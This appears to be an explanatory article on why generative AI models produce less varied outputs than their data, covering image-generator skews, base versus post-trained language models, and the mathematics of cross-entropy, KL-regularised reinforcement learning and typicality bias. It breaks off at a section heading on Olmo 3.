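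An image model can show the same landmark almost every time it is asked for a picture of a city. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) gave several OpenAI models the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" 30 times each. St Stephen's Cathedral was the main landmark in 97% of GPT Image 1's pictures, and the one remaining picture showed another church, the Karlskirche. The cathedral's share was 60% for the newer GPT Image 1.5, so newer models do not necessarily favour one landmark more strongly.

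OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the share of its Vienna pictures that show the cathedral is unknown. A share of 97% would be surprising for a city with so many famous buildings, which suggests that the model does not simply reproduce the proportions in its training data.

Text outputs have geographic defaults too. In earlier work that Liu and colleagues describe, chatbots asked to pick a country and describe its people often chose Japan, which is probably not the country English texts mention most. Similarly, how often a comparison appeared in a corpus did not by itself predict which metaphors models favoured.

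### When prompts are vaguer than captions

A comparison with the data can exaggerate the narrowing if it uses the wrong part of the data. In 2023, Stable Diffusion appeared to make gender imbalances in its training data considerably worse. Seshadri and colleagues compared training pictures for 62 occupations with pictures generated from four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training pictures and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification of the imbalance is

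$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

For engineers, 25% of the training pictures showed women, but only 10% of the generated ones did. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so the amplification was $40 - 25 = 15$ points. The average amplification across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

Much of this gap came from the captions. People are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that indicated gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among engineers, women appeared in 40% of the pictures whose captions mentioned gender and in 10% of the others. The prompts did not mention gender, so they resembled the captions that didn't either, and a model that copied those pictures proportionally would show women in 10% of its pictures of engineers.

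Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were closer to the prompts.

| Comparison with the training data | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

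The last figure is low partly because many captions state the person's gender, so the generator only has to follow the caption. For captions that don't state gender, the figure was 2.05 points. Some amplification also remained with the original prompts. Even with both restrictions, it was 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" someone in a given occupation. Mismatched captions therefore account for most, but not all, of the original effect.

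The same problem could affect any feature that people leave out of captions because it is normal. Someone who posts a picture of a round cookie will probably just write "cookie", but is more likely to mention the shape if the cookie is a star. A prompt for "a cookie" then matches captions that nearly all belong to pictures of round cookies, even if the whole collection has a wider mix of shapes.

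Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, report that 98% of generated cookies were round, and identify captions that omit such details as a key reason for low diversity. They tested 12 image generators on 100 common concepts, with about four attributes for each. Their score is the entropy $H$ of the attribute's values divided by its maximum for $m$ possible values:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{H}{\log_2 m}$$

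The score is 0 if every picture has the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. The average was 0.57 when the pictures of each concept came from several prompts and 0.44 when they came from a single prompt. A low score does not show that a generator is less varied than its data, because the values may not be equally common in the data either. Most real cookies, for example, are round.

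*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sampling procedure also affects whether outputs are more concentrated than the training data. The study varied how trained image generators produced pictures, without retraining them. One generator had been trained on pictures of handwritten digits, 90% of which had the background colour assigned to their digit. Fewer than 90% of its own pictures had the assigned colour when it removed noise in a few steps, and more than 90% did when it used many steps.

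Roos and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer. The share that fitted the stereotype of a male lawyer rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of sampling steps increased. They suggest that taking few steps introduces numerical errors that happen to produce rarer results. A trained model can therefore exaggerate or reduce a skew in its data depending on the settings, so differences between its outputs and its data reflect those settings as well as what it learned.

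### Book reviews and code

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares models' text outputs with material the models had probably learned from. It uses the term "generative monoculture" for outputs that are less varied than the human-written source material for the same task.

The book review experiment used 742 books from Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each. Each model reviewed every book ten times. A classifier scored positive reviews as 1 and negative ones as 0. The table gives the share of books whose average score was above 0.95. With at most ten reviews per book, an average above 0.95 means that every review was positive.

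| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (Llama 2 after training with human feedback) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The human reviews were usually mixed, so proportional copying would predict mixed reviews from the models. The Llama 2 base model came close to this. The two assistants built on it did not, so a lack of negative reviews in the training data is unlikely to explain why their reviews were less mixed. Asking for reviews in the style of various named people reduced the figure for Llama 2 Chat from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the human figure. The generated reviews of each book also covered fewer topics than the human ones, and a group of topics with words such as "rob" and "kill" appeared less often than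 in the source data.

Wu and colleagues chose 100 easy problems from a programming competition site. For each problem, they compared 20 correct human solutions with correct solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms and were often very similar in structure. Plagiarism-detection software gave the human solutions a similarity score of zero on every problem and the generated ones very high scores. The comparison used only correct solutions, so a lower error rate cannot explain the difference.

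Some of the narrowing was useful. The models' attempts were correct more than twice as often as people's, and their solutions tended to run faster and use less memory. Similar solutions could still be a problem if many programs end up with the same security flaw.

Wu and colleagues presume that the models had learned from the Goodreads reviews and the competition solutions, but could not confirm it. Both comparisons also set many people against repeated answers from one model, which exaggerates the gap. The sentiment results are too extreme for this mismatch to be the main explanation, and the base model's reviews were also repeated answers from one model.

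People who post reviews online also choose which books to review and write for a particular audience, while a model answers a researcher's prompt. To avoid such differences, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compare assistants with their own base models on identical prompts in *Narrowing the Horizon*, a study of what models say about climate solutions. They argue that this comparison probably underestimates the full loss of variety, because a base model is already a compressed version of its filtered training data.

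## Is the sameness already there before a model is trained as an assistant?

Some of the sameness is already there. Base models, which have only been through pretraining (the first phase of training), strongly favour certain answers, most clearly when the prompt resembles the start of an assistant's reply. Their answers to other prompts are much more varied, and they are generally more varied than the assistants developers build from them. The strong preferences are puzzling at first, because the pretraining objective should discourage a model from dropping valid answers.

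### Why pretraining should preserve variety

The loss $L$ that base models minimise is called cross-entropy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split it into two parts:

$$L = H(p_{\text{data}}) + \sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\ln\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution $p_\theta$ is from the data's. It is zero when the two match, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something in the data approaches zero.

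Suppose that 99% of the metaphors about time in the data use a river and 1% use a glacier. A model that matches these shares has a loss of 0.056. If it cuts the glacier's probability to one in a million, the loss rises to 0.138, and if it drops the glacier altogether, the loss becomes infinite. By contrast, a model that gives 1% of its probability to nonsense and divides the rest correctly has a loss of only 0.066. Cross-entropy therefore pushes a model towards including too much rather than too little.

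Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, derive an exact relation from this. Multiplying all of a model's scores $z$ by a constant $s$ sharpens or flattens its probabilities, as temperature does. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is the average score under the model's own probabilities minus the average score of the tokens in the data. At the end of training the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. It follows that the model's entropy equals its loss, on average over the contexts in the training data:

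$$H(p_\theta) = H(p_{\text{data}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Since the divergence is never negative, the model's predictions are on average at least as varied as the data. Zucchet and Linderman checked the relation on Olmo 2, an open model family, and found that entropy and loss matched closely at every size. The models erred mainly by giving some probability to tokens that did not belong, rather than by being too sure of the common ones. The relation also held in supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss. Entropy fell during fine-tuning because the example answers were less varied than the pretraining data.

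These measurements use contexts from real text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) instead let base models continue Wikipedia articles, Reddit stories and programs on their own. The entropy of each new token rose well above the models' loss on human text, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. They attribute this to odd tokens creating unfamiliar contexts, which make further odd tokens more likely. Some of a base model's variety is incoherence, so losing variety does not always mean losing ideas.

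None of this prevents repetitive responses to a particular request. A model can be too uncertain on average and still put most of its probability on one metaphor for time. Small errors in single tokens also add up over a long answer, so a low loss per token does not guarantee that a model covers the full range of answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) makes this point, but also reports a task in which next-token training covered the answers well despite a large total error.

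Cross-entropy training preserves the variety in the data separately for each context. Suppose poems compare time to hundreds of things, while cheerful web pages offering writing help nearly always compare it to a river. A base model that copied both perfectly would write varied metaphors for time after a line of poetry, but would nearly always use a river after a cheerful offer of help. It would have the lowest possible loss, and anyone who used it only as a helper would find it repetitive.

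### Favourites in base models

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found a contrast of this kind in three base models. They sampled 100 metaphors for each combination of prompt and topic (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The plain prompt for time was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Another version added "Sure! Happy to help." to the start, as an assistant might.

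With the plain prompt, the models compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm, but with the assistant's opening they used some comparisons clearly more often than others. The table gives the most common comparison for each topic and its share.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
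| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Time is again the extreme case. The median of the 15 shares is 34%, so typically about two-thirds of the metaphors used something other than the favourite. But the favourites were strikingly similar across models. In all three, the favourite was a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language, and the favourites for hope were all sources of light.

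The contrast with the plain prompt is harder to measure. Many answers to the plain prompt did not follow the pattern "time is a river", so the software often failed to identify the comparison. Fortier and colleagues count this irregularity as variety, but part of it is variety in form rather than ideas.

Examples placed before the request also changed the results. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of the metaphors about time used a river and 17% a thief. After three less conventional ones, which used a library, a garden and a kettle, the shares fell to 27% and 2%, and 26 other comparisons made up the rest. Examples about nature led to more metaphors using mist, seeds and fog. A base model therefore does not produce one dominant metaphor in every context. Conventional text leads to conventional metaphors, as expected from a model that has learned which kinds of text go together.

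These favourites may not come from pretraining alone, because recent pretraining data can include answers written by earlier assistants. An opening such as "Sure! Happy to help." is likely to make a base model imitate those answers. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models to become repetitive, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on more text of this kind. If so, some of the sameness in today's base models comes from the post-training of older models.

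### What a little fine-tuning brings out

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on a very small dataset of 950 general instruction-answer pairs from a public collection called LIMA, plus 30 metaphors they had generated with Claude. None of the 30 was about the five test topics, and the researchers excluded comparisons that might influence the results, such as comparisons to rivers.

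The fine-tuned model still repeated certain metaphors. It usually compared time to a river and nostalgia to a photograph, and often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope varied more, with a compass the most common. Across the five topics, the most common metaphor had an average share of 39%. The most common metaphors were much the same when the 30 examples used a different sentence pattern ("Like a river, time is"), but their shares were lower.

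In the next experiments, the researchers added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data, paired with the exact prompt they would use in the test. They trained a separate model for each type of addition.

| Metaphor added for each topic | Share of outputs that used it afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model's most common comparison | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common comparison | 1–12% |
| A food comparison it had never used | Failed to take hold |

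The food metaphors compared time to a sandwich, language to a potluck, nostalgia to a cupcake, doubt to a piece of sushi and hope to ice cream. After training on the sandwich metaphor, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its outputs. These runs trained only a small set of added parameters, so the researchers repeated the test while updating the whole model, and none of the outputs contained the food comparisons. But the model did begin comparing time to a sandwich once the training data contained five to seven copies of that metaphor.

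Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify existing favourites but cannot introduce new ones. The first claim is better supported than the second. Five to seven copies of a comparison that hardly anyone would expect, less than 1% of the training examples, were enough to introduce it. Commercial fine-tuning datasets are far larger, and often get most of their answers from a few sources, so the same comparison could easily occur thousands of times.

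A single copy may also have failed because the sandwich was too rare to begin with for an increase to show. When the researchers updated the whole model, one extra example raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by about seven. If the sandwich began with a probability of one in 10,000, a sevenfold increase would still leave it below one in 1,000, and a sample of 100 metaphors would probably not contain it. One example could thus have the same proportional effect on a common comparison and a rare one, but be visible only in the common one.

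The food examples had an effect even though the model never repeated them. In the same runs, the favourite's share fell in all five topics. It fell from 79% to 32% for the photograph, from 57% to 39% for the river, and by 4 to 13 percentage points for the other three. The smaller drops could be chance, but the drop for nostalgia is too large to be. Fortier and colleagues suggest that more diverse fine-tuning data might not directly solve the problem. A single unusual example per topic seems to have weakened some favourites considerably, so the idea should be tested further.

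### Does this place the origin in pretraining?

The fine-tuning results show that a model can come to favour an association that is absent from the fine-tuning data. Its association between time and rivers must come from pretraining, since none of the 980 examples taught it. That doesn't explain how strongly the model favours this association, or why it favours it over others.

If fine-tuning only revealed an existing ranking, the favourite comparisons should stay the same. For Llama, the river and the shadow remained favourites, but others differed between the base model given the assistant's opening and the fine-tuned model. The comparison for nostalgia changed from a time machine to a photograph, for language from a bridge to a map, and for hope from a light to a compass. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several competing associations for a topic and that different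 prompts or training data bring out different ones. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any later favourite could count as already present. The style of the 30 examples from Claude may also have made some comparisons more likely than others.

The researchers did not establish a direct link between the favourites and the pretraining data. A preliminary analysis found that a comparison's frequency in a corpus could not by itself predict the favourites, and they did not examine the pretraining corpora in detail. They tested only metaphors, on five topics, and fine-tuned only one base model. Within those limits the result is stable, since changing the sampling settings had little effect on which comparison came first.

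Another of their experiments measured similarity after each stage of post-training for two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. On the 100 Hivemind queries, the average similarity of a model's answers was already 0.71 to 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.81 to 0.84 at the end of post-training. They take this as a sign that convergence may begin before post-training. But the experiment left out the base models, which cannot follow such queries reliably, so the sameness could equally have arisen during fine-tuning. The lowest figure, 0.71, is also no higher than the typical similarity of answers that express different ideas on the same topic.

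Reward models also provide evidence that preferences can persist from pretraining. These models score answers during post-training, and developers usually build them from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models based on Llama favour words about agency, while those based on Gemma, a Google model, favour words about communion, or connection with others. The base models had the same difference in the probabilities they gave to words. These results don't measure how much variety is lost after pretraining.

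### Base models are still more varied

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it, at two sizes. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own assistant version gave it most of the time. The post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even distribution as the base models' answers.

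In another test, each model wrote sequences of ten random numbers. A truly random sequence usually contains some repeats, most often three, and the base models' sequences did too. The post-trained models' sequences most often had none, so they looked well mixed but were easier to predict than random ones.

Predictable players are easier to beat in games such as rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had the models play against a program that could read their probabilities and choose the best reply to the most likely move. In a version of hide-and-seek, the same kind of program searched the most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

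| Game and model size | Ideal random play | Base model | Four post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8 billion parameters | 0 | −21.6 | −25.4 to −40.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70 billion parameters | 0 | −15.0 | −21.3 to −50.1 |
| Hide-and-seek, 8 billion parameters | 71.4 | 33.8 | −13.0 to −55.2 |
| Hide-and-seek, 70 billion parameters | 71.4 | 51.0 | 6.2 to −38.0 |

The base model did best in every row, although it was far from random. West and Potts also held poetry contests on four topics, with five poems each from the base model and two assistants. Human judges chose a poem by the base model as the most original in all four contests. They never chose one as the most pleasant, and they preferred one overall in only one contest. The result is only suggestive because there were so few poems, but it agrees with the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found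 in Olmo 3 after post-training.

These findings are compatible with those of Fortier and colleagues, because 7 was also the base models' most common answer. Pretraining had created a mild preference, and post-training made it much stronger. A newer paper, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), measured this more directly by reading models' probabilities for each number instead of drawing samples. In all 15 pairs of models that gave usable answers, the tuned model was further from an even distribution than its base model. One tuned model put practically all its probability on 17.

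Some of the patterns existed before tuning. Base models gave the lowest and highest permitted numbers only 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as the average number in between, and tuned models almost never gave them. But only the tuned models avoided round numbers. Post-training can therefore add preferences as well as strengthen them, contrary to the broader claim that it only reveals existing ones.

### Must a model give up variety to avoid errors?

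A theorem about language generation is sometimes taken to mean that a loss of variety is unavoidable. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, represent all valid outputs as a set $K$, which they call a language. A learner sees examples $S$ from this set and knows only that $K$ is one of a list of candidate sets, which may be infinitely long. Let $\mathrm{supp}(G)$ be the set of outputs that the trained model $G$ could ever produce. The question is whether, with more and more examples, a model can reach

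$$\mathrm{supp}(G) = K \setminus S$$

The right-hand side is the set of valid outputs that were not among the examples. A model that reaches this point is consistent, because it produces nothing invalid, and has breadth, because it can produce every new valid output.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most candidate lists of interest, no model that writes one token at a time can both avoid errors and cover all valid outputs. The theorem applies whenever valid examples alone are not enough to eventually identify the true candidate. Suppose the valid outputs are either all whole numbers, positive and negative, or all whole numbers from some unknown minimum upward, and the lowest example so far is −40. A model that stops at −40 makes no errors, but it misses infinitely many valid numbers if there is no minimum. A model that goes lower makes errors if −40 is the minimum. More examples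 may lower the smallest number seen, but no number of them is enough to determine whether a minimum exists.

The proof is by contradiction. If a model achieved both goals, a second program could test which strings the model can produce and use the results to identify $K$, which earlier work showed is impossible for these lists. If breadth is not required, then for any countable list there is a method that eventually produces only new, valid outputs.

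The conflict resembles the asymmetry in cross-entropy. To avoid an infinite loss, a model must give some probability to everything in the data, and in practice it also gives some to things that do not belong. Pretraining therefore tends to produce models that cover the data broadly but also generate errors.

But the theorem concerns a different kind of variety from the one users notice. Kalavasis and colleagues use "mode collapse" for a model that cannot produce some valid outputs at all. A model that compared time to a river in 99.9% of its answers, and gave every other valid metaphor a tiny probability, would have full breadth by their definition. The theorem therefore does not explain why the river metaphor is so common. It also assumes a sharp line between valid and invalid outputs, which suits facts and working code better than metaphors or page designs. And because it describes what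 happens with the hardest lists of candidates as the number of examples grows without limit, it does not show how much variety a particular model loses.

Later work found less severe conflicts under other definitions. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier algorithm that eventually stops making errors and covers half of the valid outputs, spread throughout a ranking from most to least plausible. Half is the maximum in this setting because an opponent who supplies the examples can use up the other half first. They argue that the prediction of inevitable mode collapse is perhaps "increasingly out of step with empirical reality". In their own version, the model must produce each output before a deadline. A model that eventually stops making errors can then fail to cover any meaningful share, but one whose error rate shrinks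 gradually towards zero can still reach half if the deadlines are not too tight.

However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some lists of candidates, accepting a higher rate of invalid outputs does not increase breadth.

The original theorem also has an exception. If the learner sees invalid examples labelled as such, along with valid ones, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable list. Human feedback on bad answers provides roughly this kind of information, so in principle post-training could remove a base model's errors and keep its full range of valid answers.

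## What does training a model as an assistant add?

Post-training usually makes a model's outputs less varied. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers that have limited variety, preference optimisation makes it produce more of what judges tend to favour, and reinforcement learning can take one good answer that was slightly more likely than the others and make it much more likely. With suitable data or rewards, however, the same methods can make outputs more varied.

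### Copying the example answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so it pushes a model towards the proportions in the fine-tuning examples. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 40% of its answers, and a developer fine-tunes it on the answers of an older assistant that does so in 85%. A model that learns perfectly will also reach 85%, making it as repetitive as the older assistant even though fine-tuning didn't exaggerate the pattern in the examples.

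Hamilton and Mimno traced an open model's recurring story about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026).

If fine-tuning mainly copies, varied examples should produce varied outputs. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$, the collision probability is

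$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The researchers divided the model's collision probability by people's. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people.

The study fine-tuned four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved a model further from the human level. The model that started closest to it reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

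On programming problems, the Qwen models' programs were initially more varied than people's and the Gemma models' were less varied, with ratios to the human level from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four assistants. The researchers measured the programs' structural similarity because two complete programs almost never match exactly. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four ratios towards 1. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes, because the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, whereas the human programs were all accepted solutions.

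Skobelev and colleagues also show why limited training data can cause errors in either direction. Let $q$ be the model's shares after one training run, $p$ the true shares, and $b$ the average error in the model's shares over many runs. The expected ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(q) + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b\Big]$$

The variance between runs and the squared error always push the ratio up, towards repetition. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to popular answers, and it can outweigh the other two. Suppose people split 70/30 between two answers. A model that always splits 90/10 has a ratio of 1.41, and one that always splits 50/50 has a ratio of 0.86. Both ratios move towards 1 as the model's split approaches 70/30.

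These results came from fine-tuning on thousands of human answers to similar questions. Developers of assistants often use answers written by a few other models instead, and a model that copies those faithfully gives a similarly narrow range of answers. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) used human answers to fine-tune a small Llama model to match how people divide over opinion questions, and its answers to unseen questions came much closer to the human split. But a version trained on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

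### Rewards and the KL penalty

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes three common methods of preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) first trains a reward model on comparisons between answers, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO (direct preference optimisation) raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

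A common form of the goal is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a new model $\pi$, a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a reward $r$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets its strength. To find the best possible model, define a distribution $\pi^*$ in which each old probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$:

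$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$, and substituting that into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training cannot change $\beta \ln Z$, and the KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

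What this means for variety is easiest to see from the odds between two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two correct answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their proportions don't change, so a 60/40 split stays 60/40 however strong the penalty. If the rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds of the higher-reward answer increase by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so an even split becomes 88/12.

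GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that common settings lead to narrow outputs even when training works perfectly. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring output by more than $10^{43}$. A reward model would rarely give two good poems exactly the same score, so one of them would get practically all the probability. When every correct answer earns the same reward, the objective instead preserves their relative probabilities from before this training, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one.

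The answer that dominates after training may not be the one that was most common before. In one of the paper's examples, the more common answer has a reward of 0.75, and a rarer answer, initially about 15% as likely, has a reward of 1. The two end up equally likely when the penalty weight $\beta$ is about 0.13. With a stronger penalty the common answer remains more likely, and with a weaker one the rarer answer becomes more likely.

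*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. This is true only if mode collapse means that an answer disappears completely, which is the strict sense Kalavasis and colleagues use. An answer with odds of one in $10^{43}$ has not disappeared in that sense, but a user will never see it.

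Very large gaps between options do occur in assistants. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts asked for an even choice among options, models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. On some prompts, the gap was more than 14 on the logarithmic scale, or odds of over a million to one. If the odds started even, a reward difference of 0.7 at $\beta = 0.05$ would produce a gap of 14. The paper traces the problem to post-training on instructions but does not establish that a reward of this kind caused it.

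### How a small lead can grow

The formula describes the result of successful training, but the training process can also narrow outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave either answer the full reward. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which was more likely at the start. Equal rewards should have preserved the initial proportions, so unless those were already extremely lopsided, the training process must have changed them.

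A likely reason is that a model practises its common answers more often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the effect for a simplified model that chooses directly among complete outcomes. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward), then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

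Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 50% of the time. The reward is 1 for either correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. Both correct answers have the same advantage, but the first gets more reinforcement because the model produces it more often. By the time the model gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time, the first answer's share of correct responses has risen from 60% to about 83%.

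Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, but the equation does not quite support this. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the proportions don't change, so the drift depends on some outcomes having lower rewards than others. They also say that a KL penalty makes no difference to the equation, but the penalty adds a term that pulls the proportions back towards those of the reference model.

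A simulation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) supports this objection. Two separate groups of actions earned the same reward, and GRPO kept using both whenever it had a KL penalty. The danger of a growing lead is therefore greatest when models are trained without a KL penalty, as some developers now prefer.

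The same simulation also tested self-distillation, a newer method in which a copy of the model is given a correct solution and then grades new attempts word by word. The trained model ended up using only one of the two groups, however strong the penalty was. The sample solution is usually a common one, and attempts that resemble it get the most credit. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove that, as a result, even the optimal model can favour the more common of two equally correct solutions. They then trained a small Qwen model to find paths through graphs. With self-distillation, the model did well on first attempts, but further attempts solved few additional problems because it kept taking similar routes.

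### Do judges prefer familiar text?

The reward itself may favour common answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this produces a typicality bias in preference data, and that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. They use a base model's log-probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

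$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best model gives

$$\pi^* \propto e^{\,r_{\text{true}}/\beta} \times \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, the bias raises the old probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 4, so a 60/40 split becomes $0.6^4$ to $0.4^4$, or about 84/16. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60/40.

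Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating, compared with 50% if typicality had no effect.

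They also examined four other preference datasets, using five base models. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets don't rate correctness separately, so the preferred answers may simply have been better. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one dataset, so not all the preferences reflect human taste.

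Even in the HelpSteer result, some of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference for good writing. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign a higher probability to clear writing.

The amount of narrowing this bias causes is also hard to estimate. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token. If judges respond to the average, the power for an answer of $T$ tokens is $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 1.6 for a metaphor of 10 tokens but only 1.03 for a story of 200. At $\beta = 0.001$, the power for the story would be almost 4. The same bias could be negligible or severe, depending on the length of the answer and the strength of the penalty.

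Their own measurements suggest that typicality bias is not the largest cause in every model. They tracked the semantic diversity of poems from a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, which fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference optimisation with DPO. DPO roughly halved the remaining diversity, as the theory predicts, but supervised fine-tuning had already removed more than half of the original diversity.

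### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

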